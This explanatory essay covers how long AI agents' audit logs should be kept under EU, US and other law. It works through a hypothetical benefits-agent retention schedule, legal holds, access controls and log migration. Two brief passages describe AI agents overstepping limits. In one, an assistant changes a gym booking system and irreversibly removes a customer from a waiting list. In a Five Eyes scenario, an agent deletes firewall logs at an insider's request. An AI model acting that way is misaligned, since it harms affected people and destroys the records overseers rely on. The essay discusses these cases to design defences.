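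The AI Act justifies keeping only the records it requires, which may not include the full text of every model input. If the bank also stores that text, it needs a separate justification, such as its interest in answering complaints and correcting errors. That argument is reasonable for loan decisions but weaker for an agent that answers routine questions, because few people will ever need the exact text. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, which is fair if the baseline covers only the required events.

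Courts enforce the upper limit. When a German court releases someone from their remaining debts, the public insolvency register shows this for six months. The credit agency SCHUFA copied these entries and kept them for three years. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a private agency may not keep such data longer than the public register does. Helping lenders judge risk was a legitimate purpose, but it didn't justify keeping the data for an extra two and a half years.

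It is less clear whether the GDPR can shorten the AI Act's six-month minimum. The minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law. The safer reading is that only a specific rule can shorten it, and the GDPR contains no shorter period for AI logs. If the GDPR's general principle allowed companies to delete logs earlier whenever keeping them seemed disproportionate, each company could choose its own minimum.

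Under the AI Act, police who want to search recordings for a suspect's face must normally get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If a judge or authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it, even if the log is only a day old. They must still document the search in the police file, but they can record that it took place without keeping that personal data.

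The Act also limits how long a company may keep sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, that it uses to test an AI system for bias. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose, under strict conditions. The Omnibus extended this to deployers and to other AI systems under the same conditions. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In the earlier example, an auditor needed 17 months of decisions to detect a difference in refusal rates. If that test relies on ethnicity, the bank should set a retention period that covers those 17 months, and any outside auditor has to check the result before the bank corrects the bias and deletes the data.

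People can also use data protection law to delay deletion. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who needs data for a legal claim can ask an organisation to keep it and restrict its use, even if the organisation no longer needs it. This works as a personal legal hold, but the person has to request it before the log entries expire, and may not know that the entries exist.

### Explanations that depend on old records

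In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what people may learn about an automated decision (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. She asked how the agency had reached that result, and the agency argued, among other things, that its method was a trade secret.

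The court held that the GDPR entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula isn't enough, and neither is a long technical description she can't follow. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the agency invokes a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest against hers.

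A company has to know which data and which version of the system it used that day to say what it applied. To say how different data would have changed the result, it has to rerun that version with altered inputs, much like the test of removing the debts from the loan application. The phone company's customer won a ruling in 2019 that the agency's explanation was inadequate, and the dispute was still going on when the Court of Justice decided in 2025. A log kept for six months would have been deleted by then unless it was placed on hold.

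The court also ruled on a request for the log entries themselves in case C-579/21, decided in 2023. A customer and former employee of a Finnish bank had asked in 2018 who had looked at his data in late 2013. The court ruled that he could learn the dates and purposes of these consultations from the bank's log, but normally not the names of the employees. If an AI agent had looked at his data, the same reasoning would presumably let him learn when and why, as long as the entries still existed.

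Keeping records for too short a time may itself break the law. The closest precedent is *Rijkeboer*, a 2009 case under the GDPR's predecessor. A Rotterdam resident asked the city who it had given his data to over the previous two years. The city could answer only for the most recent year because it automatically erased older records. The Court of Justice found that this didn't strike a fair balance if the city kept the basic data for much longer, unless keeping the erased records longer would have burdened it excessively. An applicant could make the same argument against a bank that keeps her refusal on file for five years but deletes the records behind it after six months. Nobody knows whether a court would extend the ruling to AI logs, but the bank would find it hard to plead an excessive burden because storing text costs fairly little.

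The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that such explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. To do that, the loan applicant would need to know that the lending agent read the debts of customer 48213907, which a general description of the agent wouldn't show.

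Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so a person may still have the right to one after the records needed to answer have been deleted. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Omnibus didn't change that date, but it postponed the logging duties and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. People may therefore have trouble using the right before December 2027, and deployers who receive a request before then may have no log to consult.

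The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more specific right. If a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically, they can ask for an explanation, human involvement and a review of the decision. The lender must also document the information it based the assessment on. For consumer loans, this duty will probably matter more than Article 12, and it starts a year earlier.

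### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court order in a lawsuit can override a company's retention rules, as happened to OpenAI in the United States. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar cases. Before the order, OpenAI removed a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. The publishers complained that this was destroying evidence.

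On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order explicitly included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. It affected the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and business customers who used the API without a zero-retention agreement. Users could still delete a conversation from their screens, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open.

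The publishers argued that someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall has a reason to delete the conversation, so the deleted logs might contain more of the evidence they needed than the remaining ones. OpenAI called this speculation and said that the order forced it to break its promises to users, conflicted with privacy rules and required a lot of engineering work. One user tried to join the case and compared the order to mass surveillance. Judge Wang rejected the comparison because a private company was storing the data for a lawsuit and the government wasn't collecting it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

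OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved in October. OpenAI returned to its practice of deleting data within 30 days. It still had to keep what it had already saved, which it describes as data from April to September 2025, and to keep preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

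The dispute then moved to conversations that users had not deleted. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all were irrelevant to the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. Judge Stein upheld Judge Wang's order in January 2026. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so all of its conversations began before the preservation order, which probably contributed little to the sample.

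The publishers' concern was reasonable, since nobody can examine deleted logs later to see whether they mattered. But a random sample of the deleted conversations would have shown whether they differed from the others, with far less harm to privacy. If one in 10,000 deleted conversations reproduced a newspaper article, a sample of a million would contain about 100 examples. Sampling would have lost most of the individual cases, but the publishers later accepted a sample of the undeleted conversations too.

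The order also raised a problem for users in Europe, because the GDPR's exception for legally required storage covers duties under EU or member state law, not orders from a New York court. OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims instead, but it would have had to show that it needed each European user's deleted conversations for the lawsuit.

The order didn't apply to customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI stored none of their conversations. This gives companies worried about lawsuits a reason to store nothing.

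### Rules for particular industries

Several older or more specialised rules apply to records that AI systems produce, although few of them mention AI:

| Rule | Records | Period | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US securities brokers) | Business communications; ledgers and other main accounts | Three years; six years | Write-once storage or an audit trail |
| Regulation B (US lenders) | Loan applications and the information used to assess them | 25 months after notice of the decision for consumers | None specified |
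| California's employment regulations | Applications, personnel records and data from automated decision systems | Four years from the record or the decision, whichever is later | None specified |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Switching the system on and off, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, serious failures | No fixed period; new data overwrites the oldest | Protection against manipulation |
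| German Road Traffic Act | Time and place at which control passes between driver and car | Deletion after six months, or three years after an accident | None in the retention rule |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | At least six months | None in the retention rule |

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the most precise about how records must be stored. For 25 years it allowed brokers to keep electronic records only on write-once media. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The trail must identify any person who made a change, and the broker must be able to re-create the original record. A hash chain alone isn't enough, because it can't restore the earlier text. A broker whose AI agent writes to customers would have to keep old versions of the messages as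 well as hashes.

The loan case would end differently in the United States, because Regulation B would require the lender to keep the information it used in January for more than a year after the applicant's October complaint. The rule was written long before language models, and it is debatable whether "information used" includes every message the model read or only the credit report.

California's rule took effect on 1 October 2025 and raised the retention period from two years to four. It covers the inputs and outputs of automated hiring decisions and any data used to adapt the system to a particular employer. Once an employer learns of a discrimination complaint, it has to keep the relevant records until the case is over. The rule shows that lawmakers can set a period of years for AI records and specify the data covered. The EU's Article 12 does neither.

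Rules for cars take the opposite approach. UN Regulation 157 requires vehicles with automated lane keeping to record a short list of events, and leaves the retention period to national law. Germany sets a maximum of six months, which is the AI Act's minimum. The two rules don't conflict, because the AI Act leaves cars to vehicle law. Germany extends the period to three years after an accident, which suits cars because people usually notice a crash at once. The same rule would work badly for loan decisions, because nothing in the log marks when an agent reads the wrong person's debts.

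No binding rule appears to set a retention period specifically for AI agents. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes that testing bodies use when they apply for official recognition. Singapore's governance framework for agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers of the largest models who sign its safety chapter commit to keeping their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. In an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, that commitment would cover what the company gathered after it noticed the attack, but not the ordinary transcripts of agents whose behaviour nobody has questioned yet.

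## What should an audit-trail policy for autonomous systems decide?

The law leaves most choices about agents' logs to the organisation that runs the agents. The organisation should make these choices in a written policy before it deploys an agent, because salts, separate encryption keys and links between log segments help only if the software creates them when it writes the entries.

An agent that decides claims for public benefits is a demanding test for such a policy, because people can lose their homes through its mistakes and its log contains details of their income, health and family life. Suppose a contractor runs an agent that handles housing benefit for a county in Colorado. The agent reads each claimant's form and letters, looks up wages in a state database and sends the decision. It decides 2,000 claims a month and refuses or reduces about 400 of them. Claimants have up to two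 years to appeal, and the county has up to three years to demand money back.

These numbers and deadlines are hypothetical, but Colorado has a new law on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers eligibility for public benefits, and anyone who uses an automated system for such decisions must keep records for at least three years after each decision. This duty applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", which should include the contractor but may not include the county.

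### Which actions to cover

A policy that covers only the systems a law classifies as high-risk leaves gaps. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, discussed an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. Booking a gym class isn't a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so a policy based on legal risk categories might leave the customer who lost the place with no record of what happened.

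The policy should decide which actions to log by their effects. The contractor should log every action that changes something outside the agent's own workspace. It should also log every look-up of personal data, because a wage query may reveal the income of someone who never made a claim, even though it changes nothing.

The policy also has to cover agents that other agents start. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warn that operators can't always see these sub-agents. Each sub-agent's log entries should therefore name the agent that started it.

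### Record classes and windows

If the contractor treats the whole log as one class, it has to keep every private letter as long as the wage queries or delete the wage queries as early as the letters. Too many classes are also a problem, because someone has to sort the entries and enforce each retention window. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, a template in its Agent Governance Toolkit, lists twelve classes, but seven are enough for the benefits agent.

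For each class, the contractor can take the longest of these periods, provided privacy law allows it:

- the minimum that the law requires
- the time in which someone can appeal or reopen the decision, plus the time it takes to stop deletion
- the time by which a sufficient share of errors comes to light

The share of errors that the retention window covers should depend on how much harm an error can do. If detection delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 200 days, a 461-day window covers 90% of errors and a 921-day window covers 99%. The shorter window might be enough for gym bookings, but not for decisions that can lead to eviction.

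For the wage queries, the longest period is the three years in which the county can demand money back. Adding three months for last-minute complaints makes the retention window 39 months. An agency that deletes its records earlier can still accuse claimants after the evidence that might clear them is gone. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government used averaged tax data to demand repayment of benefits paid years earlier, and many recipients no longer had the payslips to prove their earnings.

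The policy must also specify when the retention period starts. In Colorado, a company that uses a system must keep its records for three years after the decision, while the developer must keep each record for three years after creating it. Suppose the developer writes the notes for a model version in January 2027, and the contractor still uses that version in December 2029. The contractor must keep its records of that month's decisions until December 2032, but the developer may delete the notes in January 2030, so the contractor should save its own copy of them.

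### Who can close, check and delete

To let each class expire separately, the contractor can keep only salted hashes in the chain and store the content elsewhere. It closes a segment every month, starts the next one from the old segment's last hash, and sends the county auditor a checkpoint every day. The people involved need different powers:

| Role | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Take actions that separate software logs | Write to, change or delete the log |
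| Contractor's administrator | Close segments and run approved deletions | Change a window or release a legal hold |
| County records officer | Approve deletions, place and release holds, control the encryption keys | Run a deletion alone |
| County auditor | Keep checkpoints and order tests | Write to the log |

The contractor's logging software signs the closing entries with a key that neither the agent nor its administrator can copy. If the administrator and the records officer conspired, they could delete content, but the hashes and the auditor's checkpoints would still show that it had existed.

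The Five Eyes agencies describe a scenario in which an agent that installs software updates has write access to all files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a human has reviewed and approved it.

A records officer should get one monthly list of expired claims that gives the number of entries, their dates and the claims under hold. If she had to approve expired claims one by one, she would soon stop looking at them. Deletion before the due date should require a second person and a written reason. The software then logs each deletion and its approval.

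### Legal holds

A lawsuit or a letter from a regulator obviously calls for a hold. The contractor should also place one when a claimant complains, appeals or asks for human review, and when its own monitoring finds a serious fault. The procedure could be:

1. The clerk who opens a complaint enters the claim number, and the software immediately blocks deletion of everything linked to it, including salts and encryption keys.
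2. If the fault could affect other claimants, the software pauses all deletion for that agent until the records officer has decided which records matter, within 14 days at most.
3. On the same day, the contractor asks the model provider and the owner of the wage database to preserve their copies.
4. The records officer enters the reason, the scope and a review date in the log.
5. Within a week, somebody opens a few of the held records to check that they exist and are readable.
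6. The records officer releases the hold when the case and any appeal are over, and the normal windows apply again.

The first step matters most for classes with short windows. If a class expires after 90 days, complaints arrive evenly over that time and a hold takes seven days to place, about 8% of complaints arrive while the records still exist but too late for the hold to save them. The keys are also easy to forget. If a scheduled program destroys a claim's key during a hold, the contractor has preserved data that nobody can read.

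A legal hold needs a review date because lawyers have little reason to end it. Without one, a pause in deletion meant for a single fault could last for years and turn a short retention window into permanent storage.

### Old models and settings

To rerun a decision, the contractor needs the instructions, tool descriptions and settings that were in use when the decision was made. These are small text files, so the contractor can keep each version until the records of the last decision made with that version expire. The contractor also needs the model, which may belong to someone else.

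If the contractor uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, it can keep a copy. A model with 200 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 400 GB, which costs about 45 cents a month to store at the archive price quoted earlier. The contractor also has to keep the software that ran the model, and rent suitable processors when it wants to repeat a decision.

Rerunning a rented model depends on the provider. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which makes a rerun possible in principle but doesn't give customers the right to one. The contractor should negotiate for access in disputes and for several months' notice before a version is withdrawn. If the provider won't grant access, the contractor can use the notice period to test the old version on recently refused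 claims, removing one fact at a time and saving the results. These tests may show how the model generally treated, say, a letter about a change in the household, but they can't replace a rerun for a claimant who hasn't complained yet.

Colorado's law lets a claimant whose benefit was cut ask for the system's name and version number. The records the contractor must keep may also include version numbers and lists of changes. These details identify the right model but don't let anyone run it.

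### Who may read the log

The Five Eyes agencies point out that agent systems attract attackers because they gather so much sensitive information in one place. Governments may also want the data for other purposes. In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that US health officials had given immigration authorities personal data on millions of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. A searchable log of who lives with whom would be at least as useful to those authorities.

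The policy should list the reasons staff may open the log, such as a complaint, an audit or a security incident, and require a claim number for each search. A search across many claims, such as one for everyone at an address, should need a second person's approval. A second log, which staff who read the first log can't alter, should record every search. Requests from the police or other agencies should go to the county's lawyers, and the policy should state when the county will insist on a court order. These rules reduce misuse by staff, but they can't stop a government with the legal power to demand the data.

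### A schedule for the benefits agent

A first version of the contractor's schedule might be:

| Record class | Window | Storage | What remains after expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions: queries with their arguments, results, approvals, times and model version | 39 months after the decision | Searchable log, then archive after a year | Salted hash and position in the log |
| Full model inputs, outputs and reasoning | 12 months after the decision | Ordinary storage, one key per claim | Salted hash |
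| Claimant's documents and decision letter | Seven years | County's case file | Salted hash |
| Instructions, tool descriptions and settings | 39 months after the last decision made with them | Version-controlled repository | Version name and hash |
| Debugging data | 14 days | Contractor's servers | Nothing |
| Searches of the log | 39 months | Separate log run by the county | Monthly totals |
| Closing entries, checkpoints, notices of deletions and holds | No expiry | Write-once storage, with a copy at the auditor's office | Not applicable |

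In March 2027 the agent cuts a woman's benefit because it finds wages of $1,150 a month. She falls behind on her rent, and an adviser going through her papers notices that the wages belong to her brother. He moved out in January 2027, and she told the county in a letter that February. She complains in May 2028, 14 months after the decision and two months after the full model input expired.

| Question | Answer after 14 months | Source |
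|---|---|---|
| Whose wages did the agent look up? | Her brother's | The query's argument in the action record |
| Has anyone changed that record since? | No | The auditor's checkpoint from March 2027 |
| Did an employee check the decision? | No | The approval field |
| Did the county have her letter in time? | Yes | The case file |
| Did the letter reach the model? | Unknown | The model input has expired |
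| Why did the agent count the wages as hers? | Unknown | The reasoning text has expired |
| Would the model have decided differently with the letter? | Unknown, unless the provider still offers that version | The old model |
| Did this happen to other people? | Yes, to eleven others | Action records of all claims, compared with the case files |

The county can correct the decision, repay the woman and find the eleven others. But it can't tell whether the software dropped her letter or the model failed to use it, so it doesn't know which to repair. The action record shows that the agent opened her file, but not which pages the software passed on. The contractor deleted the salt when the text expired, so an investigator can't rebuild the model's input with and without the letter and compare each version with the stored hash.

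### Keep everything, or as little as possible?

One view is that operators of high-stakes systems should keep every record, because nobody knows in advance which one a dispute will depend on. The complaint is an example, since a complete log would have shown what happened to the letter. Storage is inexpensive. At 100,000 tokens a claim, a year's text takes up about 10 GB, and ten 5 MB scanned documents per claim add 1.2 TB, which costs about $270 a year in standard storage. The objection is that one theft could expose every claim the contractor holds, which would be 240,000 after ten years.

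An operator could instead keep as little as it can. If the contractor deleted everything after 90 days, a thief would find only about 6,000 claims, but the county would have no answer for the woman, and she would suffer for the contractor's choice. If the contractor had sent each claimant her own entries with the decision letter, the woman might have noticed her brother's number within days, but the county couldn't have used her copy to find the eleven others. Very short windows are better suited to an agent that tells callers when an office is open.

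One compromise is to keep full records briefly and proofs for a long time, as the first schedule does with the model's text. In the complaint, the hash proves that the contractor recorded some particular input, but this doesn't help the woman without a copy of the text. Proofs are useful in later disputes only if readable records of the main facts last as long as the disputes do. In the example, the action records provided most of the useful evidence.

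The contractor can improve the schedule by basing the retention period on each claim's outcome. It could keep the model's text for 27 months if the agent refused or reduced a claim, which covers the two-year appeal period plus three months, and for six months if the agent approved the claim in full. It would then hold the text of 400 × 27 + 1,600 × 6 = 20,400 claims at any time, 15% fewer than the 24,000 held under the original 12-month window for all claims. The new schedule would also have preserved the evidence about the letter.

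This disadvantages people whose claims the agent approved. If the county demands money back from them after two years, both sides still have the documents and wage queries but not the model's input. An auditor comparing refusals with approvals also needs some of each. Keeping a random 5% of the approvals for the full 27 months adds 1,680 claims and still leaves the total below the original.

The change also improves human review. In Colorado, a claimant can ask for a person to reconsider an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable, and the reviewer must consider the relevant evidence that is "available". If the contractor has already deleted the model's input, the reviewer can meet this requirement without seeing it.

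A small deployer may have nobody to run seven record classes, even if its logs cost almost nothing to store. A housing charity whose agent makes 50 decisions a month, for example, produces 20 MB of text. It could put all its records in one class, keep them for 39 months, encrypt them and email the log's latest hash to its accountant every month. This simpler policy would expose few people because the charity would hold fewer than 2,000 cases at a time. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible. A company could fix a badly worded notice in that time, but it could not undo the deletion of a log.

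### What published policies recommend

Microsoft's template and the Five Eyes guidance cover different parts of the problem:

| Decision | Microsoft | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|
| What to log | Twelve record types | Actions, tool use, memory, reasoning and privilege changes |
| Windows | From 90 days to five years, or the life of the agent or model plus up to five years | None |
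| Tamper evidence | A hash chain and storage that blocks changes | Agents can't write to logs |
| Outside checkpoints | None | None, though independent monitoring systems should cross-check the logs |
| Deletion | After expiry, with a record of who deleted what | A human approves each request |
| Legal hold | Overrides every window | None |
| Old versions | Policy files and data about the model's training | Versions that the operator can return to after a fault |
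| Access | Authorised roles only | Minimum privileges for agents |

Microsoft's template would have kept the wage query if the audit entry contained the query's argument. It would have deleted the saved session state and technical traces after 90 days. The template doesn't set a deadline for placing a hold or require staff to check, when a complaint arrives, whether deletion has stopped. It extends retention until one year after an investigation ends, which is useful if new questions come up late.

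The template's rule for deletion records is too weak. Suppose the operator deletes a 2027 entry in 2030, when its three years are up. The template keeps a separate record of the deletion for one year and the audit entry about it for three, like any other audit entry. Both are gone by 2034, so an auditor who looks for the 2027 entry that year finds no explanation for its absence and can't tell a scheduled deletion from a cover-up.

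The Five Eyes agencies recommend "storage-efficient logging" that loses no critical information, but don't explain which information is critical. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so a county that followed their advice wouldn't let an agent decide benefit claims. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for comprehensive logging after the Hugging Face attack, again without specifying a retention period.

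The large AI laboratories don't appear to have published a similar schedule for their agents' records. OpenAI could search runs back to November 2025, so it had kept at least some of them for eleven months, but that doesn't commit it to doing the same next year.

### Checking the template's legal references

A policy should state the legal basis for each window so that staff can update it when the law changes. Many of the references in Microsoft's template are wrong or out of date:

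| Reference | What the template uses it for | What the provision covers |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 21-169 | The Colorado AI Act | Discrimination by insurers |
| Colorado section 6-1-1703(2) | Keeping policy decisions for three years | A risk management programme in the 2024 act; the 2026 act has no such subsection |
| AI Act, Article 12(2) | How long to keep logs | The purposes that logs must serve |
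| AI Act, Article 62 | Incident reports | Support for small companies |
| AI Act, Article 9(7) | Impact assessments | Tests in real-world conditions |
| AI Act, Article 49(4) | Records of agents' identities | Registration of police, migration and border systems |

The bill number belongs to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The state's AI Act was the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which the 2026 law replaced. The template's period of three years from the date of the decision matches the new law's, possibly by coincidence.

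The EU's six-month minimum, set by Articles 19 and 26, applies to high-risk systems. The template incorrectly describes it as a general minimum, with a longer one for high-risk systems. Companies report serious incidents under Article 73, normally within 15 days, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). The template instead cites Article 62, the number used in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so it may rely on an old draft.

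A company that follows the template would still keep its audit entries for three years, which meets Colorado's requirement and exceeds the EU's six-month minimum. But the template's errors could hurt the company in Europe, where it needs a reason to keep personal data. If a claimant asked why it had kept her entries for three years and the company cited Article 12(2), she could reply that this provision contains no retention period.

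### Testing the policy with old decisions

The contractor can test its policy by picking an old decision at random and trying to reconstruct it. The decision should come from the county's list of payments and refusals, because a sample from the log would miss any decision the software never logged. The tester shouldn't have worked on the claim or built the log, and gets a claim number, a list of questions like those in the woman's case, and a deadline of perhaps two days.

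If she can't answer a question, she writes down which record is missing and whether it expired, the software never created it, or nobody could find it. An expired record may be a reason to change the retention window. A lost one means the contractor isn't following its own policy.

Even after 20 successful tests in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Sixty successful tests in a row, or five a month for a year, lower that limit to 5%. Some tests should use records of decisions near the end of their retention window, because these are the most likely to have disappeared early or to sit in an archive that nobody has opened for years.

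The same routine can test deletion and holds. Staff can search for an expired claim in the live system, the search index and a restored backup, and should find only its hashes. They can also place a hold on an invented claim shortly before it expires and check whether it is still there the next week. Tests with real claims expose personal data to another reader, so the tester's searches should also be logged.

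### When the log's host closes

A log may have to outlast the service that stores it. In 2019 AWS launched Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB), which kept an append-only journal of every change and linked the entries with hashes. In July 2024 AWS announced that it would end the service on 31 July 2025. Even a customer who started using QLDB on the day it launched couldn't have met a six-year retention requirement with it. One user complained on AWS re:Post, in *Why has aws decided to abandon*, that the time to move was very short.

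AWS suggested moving to Aurora PostgreSQL, an ordinary database that lacks some of QLDB's protection. According to AWS's *Replace Amazon QLDB with Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL for audit use cases*, Aurora keeps no permanent, unchangeable history, so customers have to create one and store it elsewhere. They can copy every change into a separate table, but a user with the right permissions can edit that table, so AWS recommends a dedicated audit database to prevent this. Vanhove (2024), in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, objected that Aurora offers no cryptographic verification. He works for Microsoft and was promoting its competing product, but AWS's own description supports him.

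Aurora can report cancelled transactions as well as completed ones, in a stream that database administrators can't interfere with. QLDB reported only completed transactions, so a user could read data, cancel the transaction and leave no trace. The Aurora stream's contents expire unless the customer saves them.

Noah (2025) described how it moved millions of ledger records from one database to another. For a time its software wrote every change to both. The company checked the new database by sending the same queries to both, comparing their streams of changes and occasionally comparing all records. It also learned to schedule the final switch for a fixed moment, because parts of its system had treated different databases as authoritative.

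These checks can show that the records match, but not that old proofs still work. Noah's new database copies each change into a history table that blocks edits and deletions. The company calls this tamper-evident, but it mentions no hashes or outside checkpoints. An administrator who could lift the block might be able to rewrite the history unnoticed.

To keep its proofs through a move like this, the contractor should:

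1. Close the old log and have the county auditor countersign its final checkpoint.
2. Export all entries with their hashes, and not just the current state of each record.
3. Recompute the hashes on a machine outside the old service.
4. Start the new log with an entry that contains the old log's final hash.
5. Move the salts, encryption keys, legal holds and expiry dates too, and keep the software that checks the old format.
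6. Verify a few of the old inclusion proofs before the old service closes.

The same steps apply if the county changes contractors, so its contract should give it the right to a full export. Retiring an agent is also risky. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the Australian government's guidance calls for securely decommissioning agents together with their data, memory and logs. The contractor shouldn't take this as permission to delete the logs along with the agent. If it shuts down the benefits agent in 2028, it still has to keep that year's action records until 2031 or 2032.
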